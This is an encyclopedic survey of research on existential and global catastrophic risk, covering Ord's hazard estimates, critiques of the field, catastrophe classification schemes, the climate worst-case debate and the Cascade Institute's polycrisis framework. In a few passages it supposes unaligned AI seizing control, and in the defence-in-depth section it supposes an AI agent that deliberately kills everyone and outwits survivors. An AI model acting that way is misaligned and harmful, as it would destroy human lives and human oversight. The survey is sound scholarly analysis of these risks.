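# Michael Lawrence's polycrisis framework and research on existential and global catastrophic risk

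## Existential risk and the ranking of hazards, 2002 to 2021

Michael Lawrence is a researcher at the Cascade Institute, part of Royal Roads University in British Columbia, Canada. He studies how crises in different global systems, such as food, energy, the economy and the climate, cause and worsen one another. He completed his doctorate at the Balsillie School in 2020, and the school's profile, *Michael Lawrence*, lists him as a fellow of the Cascade Institute's Polycrisis Project. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) supplied the framework for that work. It defines a global polycrisis as causally entangled crises in several global systems that significantly degrade humanity's prospects. An older line of research, on existential and global catastrophic risk, has mostly taken dangers one at a time and asked which is likeliest to destroy civilisation or kill a large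 share of humanity. Its best-known ranking puts artificial intelligence (AI) first. What researchers count as a catastrophe partly determines when it matters whether they study dangers separately or together, and the usual definitions come from the older field.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being worldwide. The threshold for such a loss is a matter of convention. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) found one threshold set somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths and another at a quarter of humanity, and they call such thresholds arbitrary. A common threshold, which Cremer and Kemp (2024) mention in *Democratising Risk*, is the death of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people today.

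Existential risk is a narrower idea that goes back to *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They threaten to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

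The "potential" Bostrom had in mind was the development of a "posthuman" civilisation with enhanced or digital minds, so a humanity that survived for ever without developing one would also have suffered an existential disaster. Cremer and Kemp recount that Bostrom refined the definition in 2013 to cover the loss of potential for "desirable future development", and tied this to technological maturity, meaning roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

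Much of the interest in existential risk comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The argument often relies on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp cite a low-end estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live if humanity stays on Earth. On that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive.

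This reasoning makes the distinction between a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe very important, and drawing it requires a forecast of whether the survivors would recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing everyone is far greater than the difference between losing 99% and losing no one. Baum and Barrett object that Parfit assumes the surviving 1% would rebuild. If they did not, losing 99% could be nearly as bad as extinction. Nobody knows how likely recovery is, and Baum and Barrett call the aftermath of global catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the field.

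Three further terms come from the study of ordinary disasters. A hazard is an event or process that can directly set off harm, such as an asteroid impact or a new pathogen. A system's vulnerability determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard causes. For example, the dust cloud from an asteroid impact would starve more people if the world had one month of stored grain than if it had two years' worth. Systemic risk is the risk that a disruption in one part of a system spreads through the whole and into other systems.

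### Ord's table

Bostrom had already listed eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and runaway global warming last. He did not give a probability for each entry, but he explained that one could calculate humanity's chance of success by adding up the probabilities of every failure mode and subtracting the sum from one.

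Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, estimated existential risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) is a long interview in which Ord goes through his estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), by a researcher who writes as MichaelA, discusses the estimates that the interview groups together. "Unaligned" AI loosely means AI whose goals conflict with human values.

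| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks, such as lasting dystopia or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
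| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord used different methods to reach these figures. For natural hazards he relies on humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries. Had the risk been 1% per century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. No such record exists for new technologies. For AI, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he sees about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future in the transition, which gives 10%. For nuclear war he multiplies a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that such a war ends humanity's potential. He puts the second number so low because scientists now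 studying nuclear winter, the darkening and cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause, do not suggest that it would kill everyone. Ord finds it hard to see why industrial society would collapse in New Zealand, for example.

Ord looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and still found substantial habitable areas, so his 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change comes almost entirely from the possibility that the models have missed a mechanism. Scientists worked out nuclear winter only in the early 1980s, nearly four decades after the first atomic bomb, and Ord sees no reason to think they have now found every such effect.

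Ord calls his estimates subjective and does not expect readers of the book to feel compelled to accept them. In the caption to the table, which MichaelA quotes, he writes that each could easily be three times higher or lower. This is roughly the same as claiming that each estimate has the right order of magnitude, since rounding to the nearest power of ten changes a number by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. MichaelA doubts that anyone can know even that much about the more speculative risks. Ord's total of 1 in 6 also includes a guess about how humanity will respond. If the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks, he would put the total at about 1 in 3.

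Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged the existential risk from climate change to be lower than he had thought, partly because climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He judged the nuclear risk to be higher after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the decline of arms control.

The total is easy to check. If the eight human-caused rows are independent (Ord does not class even "naturally arising" pandemics as a purely natural risk, since travel and medicine shape them), the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one:

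0.9 × (29/30)<sup>2</sup> × 0.98 × 0.999<sup>3</sup> × 0.9999 ≈ 0.82

That leaves about an 18% chance of at least one existential catastrophe, which matches Ord's 1 in 6, or 16.7%, to well within the rounding. The total depends heavily on the AI figure in the top row. Tripling that figure raises the total from 17.8% to 36%, and dividing it by three lowers the total to about 12%, while tripling the nuclear figure raises the total only to 18.0%.

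### What a link between hazards changes

Independence between hazards is a strong assumption, and it is the first one that students of polycrisis would challenge. In an example with invented numbers, hazard A has a 2% chance of striking this century, and hazard B has a 2% chance if A has not struck. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or 3.96%, and the chance of both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

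Now suppose that A, if it strikes, raises the chance of B to 50%. The chance of at least one is still 3.96%, because the link matters only if A has already happened. But the chance of both rises to 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, 25 times as high as before.

How much the link between the hazards matters depends on which of them humanity could survive. If it could survive neither, the link does not affect the risk, because A would already have been fatal by the time it made B more likely. If humanity could survive either hazard alone but not both together, an analyst who assumes they are independent will estimate the risk at 0.04% when it is actually 1%. If humanity could survive A but not B, the relevant figure is the overall chance of B, which the link raises from 2% to 2.96%.

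Bostrom suggested in 2002 that a civilisation may never recover if it loses its technology in a cataclysm after using up its easily mined coal, oil and minerals. A civilisation can carry on after the depletion alone, and might rebuild after a cataclysm if those resources were still available.

Ord doubts that such "double catastrophes" add much risk. Two independent events with a chance of 1 in 100 each coincide with a chance of 1 in 10,000, he told Wiblin and colleagues, so the argument needs a strong correlation between them, and he has found it hard to produce numbers that support it. One of his examples is extreme climate change and pandemics. If extreme warming has a 1 in 20 chance and multiplies the existential risk from natural pandemics by ten, from a starting point of 1 in 10,000, the link adds less than 1 in 20,000. Ord admitted that few people had tried to build a better case and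 said he would welcome one. He noted that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge rated climate change a much bigger existential risk than he did, largely because of indirect effects.

Ord's approach does allow for interactions between risks. He uses the term "risk factor" for something that may never end humanity directly but makes other existential risks larger, and he measures it by how far total risk would fall if it disappeared. His main example is great-power war. He guesses that a guarantee against it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Since he puts total risk at 1 in 6, that reduction is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for the direct risk from nuclear war in the table.

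Ord also treats climate change as a risk factor. He puts its indirect contribution to existential risk at somewhere between 0.1% and 1%, compared with 0.1% for its direct effect. He mainly has in mind the strain on governments and international relations, which leaves less capacity to deal with other problems. The indirect contribution depends heavily on the size of the risks that this strain increases. If it raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, which Ord considers possible, it would add about 1.3 percentage points, several hundred times what the pandemic example yields.

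Risk factors overlap, so their shares need not add up to the total. If great-power war were eliminated, for example, removing another source of international tension would reduce risk by less. Ord is also wary of the concept, because nearly everything people already care about, such as education, affects existential risk somehow. He fears that researchers will use it to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, at the expense of neglected and specific dangers. This worry is fair, but it means that the table leaves out the interactions. A reader who remembers only the ranking will not learn that great-power war, which is missing from the table, contributes more to existential risk than most of the hazards listed.

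It is also not always clear which row a linked catastrophe belongs in. MichaelA asks whether the AI row covers systems that seize control, deliberate misuse, or also systems that work as intended but destabilise nuclear deterrence as a by-product. A nuclear war that began in this last way could be counted under AI, nuclear war, or neither.

### Whose values are in the definitions

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the most sweeping criticism of this approach in an essay that first circulated in 2021. They argue that the field's founding texts combine three uncommon beliefs: transhumanism, which values the move to posthuman forms of life; total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being; and a strong form of longtermism. They say these beliefs are built into the definition of existential risk. Under Bostrom's definition, if humanity lived sustainably and equitably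 for a billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this absurd, and they think it is undemocratic for a small, unrepresentative group to define the dangers facing everyone.

Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, seems to escape the charge because it leaves "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then work out what its potential is, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential that has not yet been defined. Getting to safety also involves choices on which values clash, such as whether slowing technological progress is a precaution or, as a transhumanist would see it, a danger. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's wording in one respect,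 because readers can see the values in it and reject them. They propose studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of what would be lost.

A longtermist has a decent answer to part of this. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the case for preventing existential catastrophe does not depend on astronomical numbers of future people, because such a catastrophe would destroy everything that people now value, every cultural tradition they have tried to protect, and all the good they could still do. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction. A critic of longtermism can also accept the probabilities in Ord's table, since they are empirical claims. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and who believes that there is a 1 in 10 chance of AI killing them all, has good reason to rank AI first.

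The answer is weaker for catastrophes that leave survivors, such as nuclear war. Ord gives a full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance this century. Such a war would very probably kill more than a tenth of humanity, so its risk would be about 1 in 20 in a ranking of global catastrophic risks. Ord lists it at 1 in 1,000 only because he thinks humanity would nearly always recover. Engineered pandemics would also move up in a ranking of global catastrophic risks, and perhaps AI would too, so the new order is hard to predict. But the hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war in his table results in large part from a partly moral choice about which outcomes to count.

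Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's method, and this criticism holds even if one accepts longtermism. Specialists in disasters and climate treat risk as the joint product of hazard, vulnerability, exposure and people's responses. Existential risk research, they write, mostly equates risk with hazard and then looks for the one hazard that could kill everyone. They think this favours speculative dangers, because data limit what anyone can claim about the climate, while nobody could rule out a story about AI. They formed this view before today's AI systems existed. They mention a few attempts to improve on this approach, including a 2018 classification by Shahar Avin and colleagues that starts from the critical systems a catastrophe would damage, but found that these had seen little use.

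They think researchers should still study hazards, but argue that studying only hazards misses some dangers. Their best example is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying does not appear to threaten humanity directly. But if it had been masking a large amount of warming when a war, a volcanic eruption or a solar flare disabled the equipment for a long period, that warming would arrive quickly, in a world already struggling with the first disaster. Someone who listed the spraying and solar flares separately would see two small risks and miss the danger of the two together.

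## Systems thinking within catastrophic risk research, 2018 to 2022

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Avin, Wintle and colleagues at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, included the sudden failure of a planet-cooling scheme in a list of eight possible catastrophes. In their view, most earlier research had traced a path from a single event to mass death, usually within a single discipline. An asteroid specialist and a nuclear strategist could therefore share a concern without realising it. Avin and colleagues proposed describing every scenario by the critical systems it damages, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that allow it.

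### Three dimensions of a catastrophe

Avin and colleagues define a critical system as any system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They arrange dozens of these systems in levels, with the physical conditions for life at the bottom, cells and organs above them, and ecosystems and the technologies that supply food, power and health care at the top. The higher systems depend on the lower ones. Failures near the bottom can kill people directly, while those near the top remove what keeps the population at its present size, and the unrest that follows may do more harm than the original breakdown.

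Most failures, such as a regional crop failure, stay local and are not global catastrophes, so the scheme also records what could spread a failure across the world. Wind and water spread dust and toxins. Airports spread disease, and an attack on power plants and mines can move through digital networks as fast as people can communicate. Some threats, such as viruses, computer worms and ideologies, also copy themselves.

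The remaining dimension concerns people and institutions. Individuals think in the short term, agencies have bad incentives, and states with unresolved conflicts fail to cooperate. Avin and colleagues give the example of the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had to promote it.

An asteroid impact involves all three dimensions. Humanity lacks the technology to deflect the asteroid, which is a failure of mitigation. The impact raises dust, which the atmosphere spreads around the planet. The dust blocks sunlight for so long that the global food system, a critical system, breaks down.

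Avin and colleagues applied the scheme to asteroid impact, volcanic super-eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, weaponised AI and the abrupt end of a planet-cooling programme. They chose these eight because they were familiar and plausible and included both natural and human-caused threats. They gave no probabilities and so did not rank weaponised AI against the other scenarios, whereas Ord ranks unaligned AI highest. Their table has critical systems along one side and spread mechanisms along the other. Each scenario appears as a letter in every cell where it could do global damage, and cells with more letters have a deeper colour.

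The most useful result comes from the cells that contain many hazards. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war differ greatly, but all three could fill the upper atmosphere with dust or smoke, which would block sunlight and cause famine. Foods that need no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood, would help against all three, whereas deflecting asteroids would help against only one.

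Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a sunlight-blocking disaster this century is 0.01% from asteroids, 0.1% from super-eruptions and 1% from nuclear war. A planner who considers only asteroids will see a 1 in 10,000 chance that the world ever needs such foods, and will probably not prepare them. Adding the other two hazards raises the chance to about 1.1%, more than a hundred times as high. A planner who started from nuclear war would already have counted about nine-tenths of that risk, so grouping hazards changes the conclusion most for someone who began with a minor one. Avin and colleagues note that usefulness against several risks does not settle a measure's priority, which also depends on probability, cost and how well the measure works.

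The scheme classifies scenarios but does not model them. A letter in a cell can indicate that nuclear war could disrupt the food supply by way of the atmosphere, but the table does not show what hungry states would do next, whether their reactions would make a second war more likely, or how long any of this would take. Two letters in the same cell mean that two disasters could each damage the same system, not that one could cause the other. Avin and colleagues wanted research on cascades from one kind of disaster to another, but their table cannot represent feedback or change over time.

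The table also leaves out the third dimension, prevention failures, because including it would split each scenario into many. A pandemic that begins because governments neglected to monitor animal diseases calls for a different policy from one that begins with a laboratory leak, yet both appear in the table as "natural pandemic".

### Vulnerability and layers of defence

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, approached the problem from law and disaster studies. They broke existential risk into three factors:

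existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Exposure is the point of contact between a hazard and a vulnerability. An earthquake, for instance, is dangerous only if there are buildings or institutions in the earthquake zone that would fail under it. Because the factors multiply, a weak hazard can be deadly if the others are large. This is why Liu and colleagues want more attention paid to "boring" apocalypses, in which a fragile civilisation declines slowly under pressures that would not look existential individually.

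They also sort vulnerabilities by their origin. Some are unavoidable, such as the human need for food and air. Others come from omission (the lack of a working defence against asteroids), negligence (global dependence on a few uniform staple crops) or intention (a state keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false). Law and policy can more easily change the later types in this list.

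Liu and colleagues attach no units or numbers to the terms in the equation, so it serves only as a list of factors. They concede that it adds little for a few extreme hazards against which no amount of social resilience would help, such as a physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable. They think it adds a good deal for AI. AI surveillance might stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it might also strengthen a dictatorship, or weaken deterrence by revealing the location of hidden nuclear weapons. An analyst who looks only for a hostile superintelligence would overlook these effects.

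The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom founded, produced a scheme that is easier to calculate with. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), imagine three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover. The probability *p* that a given risk causes extinction is then

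*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. With invented values of 10%, 20% and 5%, *p* is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of the three halves *p*. An equal cut in percentage points has unequal effects: lowering *e* from 5% to 3% reduces *p* by 40%, while lowering *g* from 20% to 18% reduces it by only 10%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor one can halve most often for the money. Since each layer gets harder to improve as spending on it grows, a large budget should usually cover all three.

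A large asteroid is an exception. Its impact would cause global damage almost immediately, so *g* is close to 100% and money spent on response would be wasted. The money should go to deflection and to securing food. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues thus arrive at much the same food policy as Avin and colleagues, but by considering a single hazard.

The formula also helps explain why a longtermist ranks AI above nuclear war. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so its *e* is low. In the AI scenario that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider, an agent deliberately kills everyone. Such an agent could anticipate and defeat survivors' plans, so the scenario's *e* may be much higher.

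The formula is exact for a single risk because *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier failures, but it is harder to apply when one action changes several factors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention travel restrictions in a pandemic, which might slow both the spread of a disease and research on a treatment. If the restrictions halved *g* and doubled *e*, the risk of extinction would not change. They acknowledge that they have not modelled interactions between layers or between different risks.

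They do discuss such interactions in words, including double catastrophes, in which the first disaster weakens the defences against the second. As a small historical parallel, they describe the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, where congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway and two collided. They also cite a 2015 model of "synchronous failure" by Thomas Homer-Dixon, later a co-author of *Global polycrisis*, and colleagues, in which several slowly accumulating stresses leave a system vulnerable to a cascade. They conclude that it is an open question whether it is better to reduce specific risks, clusters of risks or these underlying weaknesses.

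### Climate Endgame

Luke Kemp and Cremer had criticised the field for treating risk as if it were only hazard. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried to correct this for one hazard, climate change. The eleven authors include several prominent climate and ecosystem scientists, such as Johan Rockström, who also co-wrote *Global polycrisis*. The article is a research agenda and contains no new model of collapse.

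"Climate Endgame" defines a "global decimation risk" as the probability of losing at least 10% of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. A "global catastrophic risk" is defined the same way, but with a loss of 25%. Kemp and colleagues admit that the thresholds are partly arbitrary. They intend 10% to mark a loss with historical precedent and 25% to mark one without. They treat extinction separately and avoid the usual definition of existential risk, for reasons like those Kemp had given with Cremer. They define "extreme climate change" as warming of 3°C or more above preindustrial levels by 2100.

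Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected warming of 3°C or more. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, had noted that few studies estimated the total global damage at that level. Text-mining studies found that IPCC reports covered such warming less than its likelihood warranted, and that their focus had shifted over time towards 2°C and below. In the literature on climate and health, only 189 of 2,143 papers discussed the more extreme health effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. Kemp and colleagues attribute the neglect to the Paris Agreement's targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, climate scientists' reluctance to seem alarmist, and the difficulty of analysing complex risks.

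Kemp and colleagues expect most deaths to come from what they call "four horsemen": famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases carried by animals such as mosquitoes. In the four regions that grow the most maize, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. They also project that by around 2070, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. Many of these places are in politically fragile states.

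None of these figures is an estimate of deaths. A bad maize harvest becomes a famine only if stocks are low, trade fails or people cannot pay. The article then turns from the hazard itself to the systems it affects. Warming could set off other dangers, such as war, or weaken many systems at once until they fail together. It could also be a latent risk, manageable in ordinary times but able to prevent recovery after a disaster such as nuclear war.

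Kemp and colleagues sketch such sequences in a causal loop diagram, in which different styles of arrow show whether one variable amplifies or dampens another. Where arrows form a closed loop, a change can return to its starting point and grow. For example, a poor harvest may lead a government to ban food exports, which raises prices abroad and prompts other governments to do the same. The table of Avin and colleagues cannot represent such a loop, while Lawrence and his colleagues use causal diagrams to do so. But the climate diagram is a sketch without magnitudes or delays, so readers cannot use it to determine which loops would dominate or whether dampening forces, such as emergency aid and new trade routes, would stop the cascade.

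The agenda has four questions:

1. Could climate change cause mass extinctions?
2. By what mechanisms could it kill or sicken people on a massive scale?
3. How vulnerable are societies to cascades that it sets off, for example through conflict, political instability or financial crisis?
4. How can researchers combine this evidence, and evidence on other global dangers, into an "integrated catastrophe assessment"?

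The proposed assessment would go beyond existing economic models of climate change, which mostly leave out mass deaths and cascades. Researchers would use experts and simulations to map the links between risks. They would then test the resulting network against standard disaster scenarios and look for shortages, breakdowns and drastic reactions such as export bans. A scenario might include a large volcanic eruption, a solar flare, or a war between great powers over climate policy. Kemp and colleagues expect the assessment to produce only rough probabilities, and want citizens to deliberate over the results.

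The method begins with one hazard and follows its effects through many systems. This suits a government that wants to know how dangerous warming is, but it is less useful for finding out what makes societies fragile in general, because every chain starts with the climate and other dangers are considered where they interact with warming. An analysis that started from the food system would trace the effects of wars, pests and fuel prices as carefully as those of warming, and it might show that addressing warming was not the cheapest way to intervene. In 2025, Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues examined systemic contributions to catastrophic risk more generally.

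### The dispute over worst cases

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed that catastrophic scenarios deserve study but denied that scientists had neglected them. They found that about half of the mentions of scenarios in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts referred to RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5. They wrote that researchers now widely consider the future described by both scenarios, one of very high fossil fuel use, implausible. They also objected to SSP3-7.0, a coal-heavy future without climate policy, which Kemp and colleagues had used for their figure of 2 billion people in extreme heat.

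Burgess and colleagues preferred a lower scenario, with 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100, as a plausible high end. Projected economic damage from such warming ranged from about 2% to 15% of world output in 2100. Even under a pessimistic growth projection, income per person would more than double in most countries. Burgess and colleagues also warned that fear of catastrophe can do harm. Mistaken forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion, including under China's one-child policy.

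The reply came in the same journal on the same day. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, accepted that the highest emissions scenarios looked unlikely, but argued that stronger responses from the Earth system, or a longer period of emissions, could still produce the same temperatures. They also accused their critics of confusing high warming with catastrophe. Overall risk depends on at least five layers: emissions, the Earth system's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer independently had a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, the chance of catastrophe somewhere in the chain would be

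1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 4.9%

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The 99% is only an illustration, and with 99.9% the result falls to 0.5%. More importantly, the calculation treats a failure in any one layer as sufficient for disaster, whereas the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues requires every defence to fail. If all five of these layers had to fail, independently and with a 1% chance each, the chance of disaster would be one in ten billion. Reality must lie somewhere in between, because very high emissions harm people only through their effects on the climate, while a very fragile society might collapse after a modest shock. The layers are also not independent, as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge. If failures tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than 4.9%, but the chance of several at once is higher.

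Later work has supported the critics on emissions. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models. They judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, writes that this project also retired SSP3-7.0 as implausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues name only SSP5-8.5 in that judgement, though their new highest scenario has lower emissions than SSP3-7.0.

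Projected temperatures have moved less in the critics' favour. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The central estimate for 2100 in the highest scenario fell from 4.7°C to 3.3°C. In a scenario that freezes climate policies as they stood in 2025, warming reaches 2.9°C, with a range of 2.2–3.9°C, and has a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. This scenario is a benchmark, not a forecast, but it gives a slightly less than even chance of reaching the 3°C that Kemp and colleagues call extreme, without any revival of coal. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* (2026) also supports the reply, at least for the physical climate, and warns against relying on the average of many models.

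Neither the old scenarios nor the new ones can be used to determine whether warming would set off cascading failures in society. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that their scenarios assume climate change has no effect on the societies that produce the emissions, and that this assumption matters most at high levels of warming. The projection of rising income that Burgess and colleagues cite also leaves out climate damage, and their estimates of that damage come from a separate study. Kemp and colleagues distrust economic models of such damage and would treat climate policy as insurance against the worst outcomes. The two sides now largely agree on how much carbon dioxide people are likely to emit, but they still disagree widely about how much warming a society can take before its other systems begin to fail, a question on which there is much less evidence.

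## The Cascade Institute's polycrisis framework, 2022 to 2024

In *Synchronous failure*, published seven years before "Climate Endgame", Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) tried to explain how trouble in one global system spreads to others. They objected to the popular phrase "perfect storm" because it implies that global crises coincide by chance, and argued that the crises increasingly share underlying causes. Thomas Homer-Dixon founded the Cascade Institute, where he and Lawrence later developed a framework that builds on this model.

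### Synchronous failure

Homer-Dixon and colleagues start from three long-term trends. The human economy has become very large relative to the natural resources it uses. Connections between markets, machines and people have become denser and faster. Institutions, technologies and farming methods have become more alike, so a disturbance spreads further and reaches places with similar weaknesses.

Stresses build up slowly in a system until they exceed its capacity to cope, and then the system changes abruptly. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call this a "long fuse big bang". If researchers could measure both stress and coping capacity, they could express the threshold as a ratio of one. Several stresses usually act at once, and a sudden failure at one point can spread through a tightly connected network.

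If the stresses on a system add up, any one of them may be enough to overload it, so removing one may still leave others that cause a crisis. If they multiply, each is necessary, just as a malaria outbreak needs both mosquitoes and the parasite, so removing any one prevents the crisis. Homer-Dixon and colleagues think only empirical study can settle which description fits a given crisis.

The main example in "Synchronous failure" is the crash of 2008. Homer-Dixon and colleagues connect the banking crisis to the price of oil, which rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June, then fell below $50 by the end of the year. Cheap credit had sped up growth in Asia and increased demand for oil. In the outer suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, many homeowners had weak finances and long commutes. When petrol passed $4 a gallon in early June, more of them could no longer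 afford their houses, and defaults soared. Securities backed by their mortgages lost value, and after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, banks stopped trusting one another. World trade shrank, and the price of oil fell with it.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe the petrol price as only a possible trigger, and note that researchers have not agreed on one. Risky American mortgages were already in trouble by then, so expensive petrol may only have hastened the crash.

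Their argument also applies to recovery, which Baum and Barrett call the largest uncertainty in research on global catastrophes. In the past, societies outside a region hit by disaster could supply money, materials and knowledge for rebuilding. In a tightly connected world, a major crisis is more likely to reach everyone, so fewer unharmed societies could help. Even New Zealand, where Ord expects industrial society to survive a nuclear war, might lose most of its trading partners. Homer-Dixon and colleagues do not estimate how much this would matter.

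### From catastrophe to significant harm

The word "polycrisis" goes back to a 1999 book by Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern. In April 2022, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon (2022), in *What Is a Global Polycrisis?*, gave it a strict definition. A global polycrisis was "any combination of three or more interacting systemic risks" that could set off a runaway failure of natural and social systems and degrade humanity's prospects "irreversibly and catastrophically". They borrowed this threshold of harm from research on global catastrophic risk, and compared the two concepts in a table:

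| Type of risk | Systems where it originates | Scale | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | One | Possibly regional, continental or global | Usually short of catastrophe, probably reversible |
| Global catastrophic risk | One | Global | Catastrophic and irreversible |
| Polycrisis | Three or more | Possibly regional, continental or global | Short of catastrophe, possibly reversible |
| Global polycrisis | Three or more | Global | Catastrophic and irreversible |

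In this version, a global polycrisis differs from a global catastrophic risk only in the number of systems where it begins. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon set the minimum at three because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Two risks can combine in one way, three in four ways (three pairs and one triple) and eight in 247 ways. But the growth is gradual at first. The table also has no row for a danger that begins in two systems, which is how Homer-Dixon had earlier described the 2008 crisis.

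The definition soon changed. In July, Homer-Dixon, Renn and colleagues (2022) described a global polycrisis as a "single, macro-crisis" of runaway failures, still with irreversible effects. Later that year, Lawrence became lead author of the April paper's revised version, *What is a global polycrisis?*, written with Janzwood and Homer-Dixon. His own essay, *Polycrisis*, gave the new definition, in which crises in several global systems become causally entangled in ways that significantly degrade humanity's prospects. This may cause a long fall in the quality of life or escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. *Global polycrisis* kept this wording in 2024, and its six authors acknowledge that they left the threshold of harm somewhat ambiguous.

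The revision also replaced risks, which may never materialise, with crises that are already hurting people. This allowed Lawrence and colleagues to argue in 2024 that the world was in a global polycrisis, citing the after-effects of Covid-19, inflation combined with low growth, unstable food and energy prices, conflict between great powers, political unrest and extreme weather. Under the April definition, they could have said only that these troubles might lead to a catastrophe.

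The lower threshold makes the concept easier to apply to current events but harder to compare with Ord's table. A decade of inflation, hunger and unrest could be a severe polycrisis without coming close to ending humanity's potential. A government could accept that the world is in a polycrisis and still agree with Ord about which dangers are most likely to be existential.

### Stresses, triggers and crises

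The 2024 model begins with a single system. Lawrence and colleagues picture its state as a ball in a basin. Everyday disturbances jostle the ball, but the sides of the basin keep it from leaving, just as markets, laws or natural processes keep a system within its usual range.

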